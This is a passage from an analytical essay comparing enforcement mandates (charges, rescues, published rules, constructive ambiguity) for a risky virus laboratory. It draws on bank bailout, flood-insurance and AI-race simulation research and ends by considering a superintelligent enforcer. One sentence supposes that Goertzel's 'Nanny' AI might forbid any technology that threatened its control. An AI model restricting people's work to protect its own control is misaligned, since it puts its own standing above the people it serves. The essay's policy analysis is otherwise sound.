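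Alternatively, the enforcer could charge only laboratories that had skimped on care, as under a negligence rule. A careful director would then ignore the 6 a year that attempted disasters and false alarms still cost society, and would keep open some laboratories worth slightly less than they cost. The strict charge causes a much larger error in this example, because it closes every laboratory worth less than 123 a year. It makes more sense where even careful work is still very dangerous. Shavell notes that the law reserves strict liability mainly for such activities, including the use of explosives.

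### Five mandates for one laboratory

The table compares the same laboratory under five mandates. The enforcer stops nine in ten attempts whenever it acts and raises one false alarm per century, except under the last mandate, where it helps only half the time and raises half as many false alarms. The final column subtracts all costs to society, except inspectors' wages, from the laboratory's value of 100.

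| Mandate | Care bought | Disasters per 100,000 years | Yearly gain or loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 4.6 | 100 | −5 |
| Silent rescue at the last moment, no charge | 2.3 | 100 | −12 |
| Rescue with a charge of 11,500 | Laboratory closes | 0 | 0 |
| Early prevention under published rules | 7.0 | 1 | 87 |
| Rescue for bystanders, while the laboratory bears its own loss | 4.6 | 10 | 79 |
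| Free help half the time, at the enforcer's discretion | 4.0 | 100 | −7 |

Moral hazard should dominate under silent rescue. A director who did not know about the enforcer would take as much care as if she were alone, but 1,000 laboratories would notice the absence of disasters before long. They would expect about one disaster a year between them, and the chance of five years without any would be under 1 percent. They might then conclude that somebody was protecting them or that the viruses were less dangerous than they had thought, and either belief would make them careless. Swedish municipalities borrowed more after their neighbours had received grants, which supports the expectation that people will notice who gets rescued.

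Heavy punishment should mostly cause excess caution among actors who can pay, earn modest sums from the activity and cannot trust the enforcer to tell real danger from apparent danger. The closest examples are the Asian governments that built up reserves after the IMF imposed harsh terms and the euro countries that did not use the rescue fund's cheap pandemic credit. Moral hazard persists among actors who cannot pay, and a large enough gain can outweigh any charge. If the laboratory were worth 1,000 a year to the director, she would keep it open and accept the false alarms. A heavy charge therefore favors the most profitable activities, which may not be the safest.

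Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found over-restraint in simulated AI races when sanctions were strong. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* models 100 developers who race in pairs and copy whichever strategies earn the most. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's later experiment, a developer can skip precautions to move faster, but a winner that did so may suffer a setback and lose everything. If skipping precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster, the developers as a group do better by skipping them when the chance of a setback is below 33 percent. Above 78 percent, safe development prevails without sanctions or rewards. Between those thresholds, developers skip precautions although they would all do better with them.

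Some developers in the simulation could slow a rival that had skipped precautions by giving up some of their own speed. This reduced unsafe development in the middle range of risk, where it was harmful. But when giving up a little speed slowed the rival a lot, it also reduced fast development in the low-risk range, where it was useful, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewarding safe rivals did not cause over-regulation, though it usually did less to prevent unsafe development in the middle range. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions may work better when people can tell early that the risk is high. In their model, rivals do the punishing, and a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. If setbacks also killed bystanders, fast development would be beneficial over a smaller range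 of risks, and strong sanctions would less often be excessive.

Early prevention under published rules performs best in the table because the table assumes that inspectors see everything. The director must buy 7 units of care or close, and a careful laboratory pays nothing when the enforcer makes a mistake. If inspectors could see only 5 of the 7 units, she would buy only those 5, and disasters would rise from one to about seven in 100,000 years. Adding a charge of 3,000 for each stopped attempt would roughly halve that number, and the laboratory would stay open. Published rules therefore invite moral hazard in whatever they leave out, as when banks chose assets whose official risk weights were too low. They invite over-restraint when they forbid too much, as Goertzel's Nanny might do with any technology that threatened its control. Nuclear licensing is the best support for this mandate,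 while Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings show that published rules can fail when nobody enforces them.

Under the fourth mandate, the enforcer keeps the virus from spreading but leaves the director to cope with her ruined laboratory. Her loss works like a charge equal to L, so she takes as much care as she would alone. Only laboratories that had an accident bear this loss, so false alarms do not frighten her into closing. This mandate should cause little recklessness or excess caution as long as the risk-taker has plenty to lose from the danger itself. A director with only 5 to lose would still take no care, and an aggressive state that expects to gain from a war is in a similar position.

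Evidence from American banks in the 1930s supports this mandate, since banks whose shareholders stood to lose more got into distress less often. Deposit insurance is the hardest case for the mandate, because it protected the depositors who had been keeping banks careful. Few bystanders could supervise a virus laboratory the way depositors supervised banks, though its insurers and neighbours might.

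### Keeping people guessing

The enforcer could also keep secret whether it will help. Central bankers call a refusal to announce their rescue policy "constructive ambiguity." Vinogradov (2010) notes that the usual justification is that it discourages banks from taking excessive risks.

In the laboratory model, an enforcer that acts at random does not improve safety if the director knows the odds, because she again adjusts her care to cancel any change in protection. Disasters fall below 100 in 100,000 years only if she underestimates how often the enforcer acts. If she believes it acts a quarter of the time when it actually acts half the time, there are about 71 disasters over that period.

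In one experiment, the prospect of government aid clearly reduced flood insurance purchases only when people knew the odds of receiving it. Robinson, Botzen and Zhou (2021), in *An experimental study of charity hazard*, asked 200 students in Amsterdam whether they would insure a house against floods at various prices. "Charity hazard" is the tendency to go without insurance because one expects help from the government or from charity. Some students were told that the government would certainly pay half of any uninsured loss, and others that it had a one-in-two chance of paying all of it. In both groups, the share who bought insurance was about 10 percentage points lower than among students who could expect no aid. A third group heard from two political commentators, one sure that the government would pay everything and the other sure that it would pay nothing. The share who bought insurance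 in that group was only about 3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

That comparison alone is too imprecise to rule out a larger fall. But the 73 students who faced both the one-in-two chance and the disagreement between commentators were about 8 points less likely to insure when they knew the odds. Students who disliked unknown odds the most accounted for much of the difference. The stakes were low, since only about a quarter of the students were paid for one of their choices, nearly always €60 or less. The experiment also measured only whether people insured against a flood, not whether they did anything to make one less likely or less damaging.

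Interviews with householders support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance* (Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues, 2010) uses telephone surveys conducted after the 2005 floods in the Austrian region of Tyrol and in Upper Bavaria in Germany. Austria has had a permanent disaster fund since 1966, which normally pays 20 to 30 percent of a loss. Germany had no such fund, but its politicians sometimes paid generously, especially before elections. People who thought flood relief was the government's job were willing to pay less for insurance, and the reduction was larger in Austria. This difference between the countries was only weakly significant in the first set of estimates, but became stronger with a statistical method better suited to the data. The surveys produced only 223 usable answers. All the German households surveyed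 had suffered flood damage, but only about a third of the Austrian ones had, so the disaster fund may not explain all of the difference.

Actual purchases are harder to interpret, because places that flood often buy more insurance and also receive more relief. According to Robinson and colleagues, an early study of American flood insurance found that relief and insurance rose together, probably for this reason. Later researchers used election timing and political importance to isolate relief that had little to do with flood risk, and found that individual grants reduced insurance purchases.

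People may learn unknown odds through experience. Robinson and colleagues suggest that someone who has lived through many floods can estimate the chance of compensation. The 1,000 laboratories under a free enforcer would together make about ten attempts a year, and within a few years their directors could estimate how often it had helped. Ambiguity is therefore most likely to encourage care against dangers that hardly ever arise.

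Eijffinger and Nijskens's *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* gives a better reason to help at random. In the model, if the lender can commit to rescuing banks only some of the time, a bank holds more capital and cash than required, unless these are too expensive. But the lender has to refuse the rescue when the draw goes against the bank, and a backstop enforcer could hardly do that.

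Nosal and Ordoñez's *Uncertainty as Commitment* avoids this difficulty. In its model, when the first banks get into trouble, the government waits to learn more because it does not yet know what kind of crisis it is facing. The worst-performing bank bears the cost of the delay, so each bank tries to be less risky than its rivals. In Farhi and Tirole's model, by contrast, banks want to fail together if they fail. An enforcer cannot let the first pandemic spread while it investigates, but it could stop the virus at once and delay its decision on whether the laboratory may reopen, so that the delay affected only the director.

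Ambiguity can also cause excess caution. Vinogradov suggests that doubt about how governments would respond to bank failures helps explain why money did not flow smoothly to businesses despite efforts to make banks sounder. Some of the missing loans would have been safe. Ambiguity can also lead those involved to hold different beliefs about whether the backstop will act, as when an ally expects its protector to defend it but a neighbour doubts that it will.

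An enforcer could instead be unpredictable about inspections. Calford and DeAngelo suggest in *Ambiguity and enforcement* that unmarked police cars make drivers who dislike uncertainty more cautious, because they cannot tell how closely the police are watching. This takes no protection away from bystanders. Calford and DeAngelo add that police forces that depend heavily on fines have a reason to use marked cars, which leave drivers less uncertain and so less cautious and easier to fine. An enforcer that kept the charges it collected might similarly prefer its subjects to be a little careless. Uncertainty about when inspectors will come should also cause less excess caution than uncertainty about what the rules forbid, because a careful laboratory can pass an inspection on any day.

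### Where the analogies fail

None of the past guarantors had complete information. Bank supervisors read accounts that hid losses, euro area ministers relied on Greece's false figures, and NATO could not always tell who had provoked whom. Much of the difference in results between the mandates for the laboratory comes from false alarms and from care that inspectors cannot see. An enforcer with perfect information could use almost any of the charging schemes above and get nearly the same result.

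A superintelligent enforcer might see almost every shortcut people take, but there is no record of how people behave under a guarantor like that. They might take more care because they could not hide anything. They might also avoid work in which near misses are common, such as research on dangerous viruses, if they did not trust the enforcer to judge near misses fairly.

People could also correct the mandate after past failures. American states rewrote their constitutions after the defaults of the 1840s, and nuclear operators set up an inspection body after Three Mile Island. If an enforcer failed to stop human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Even a lesser catastrophe could make S too large for the formula to give a usable charge. If a disaster cost society 100 million instead of 100,000, an enforcer that stopped nine attempts in ten would have to charge about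 11 million for each attempt it stopped, and a laboratory with 1,000 to lose would pay almost none of it. The enforcer would have to rely on inspections and early prevention instead, and its designers could not test those rules by letting them fail.
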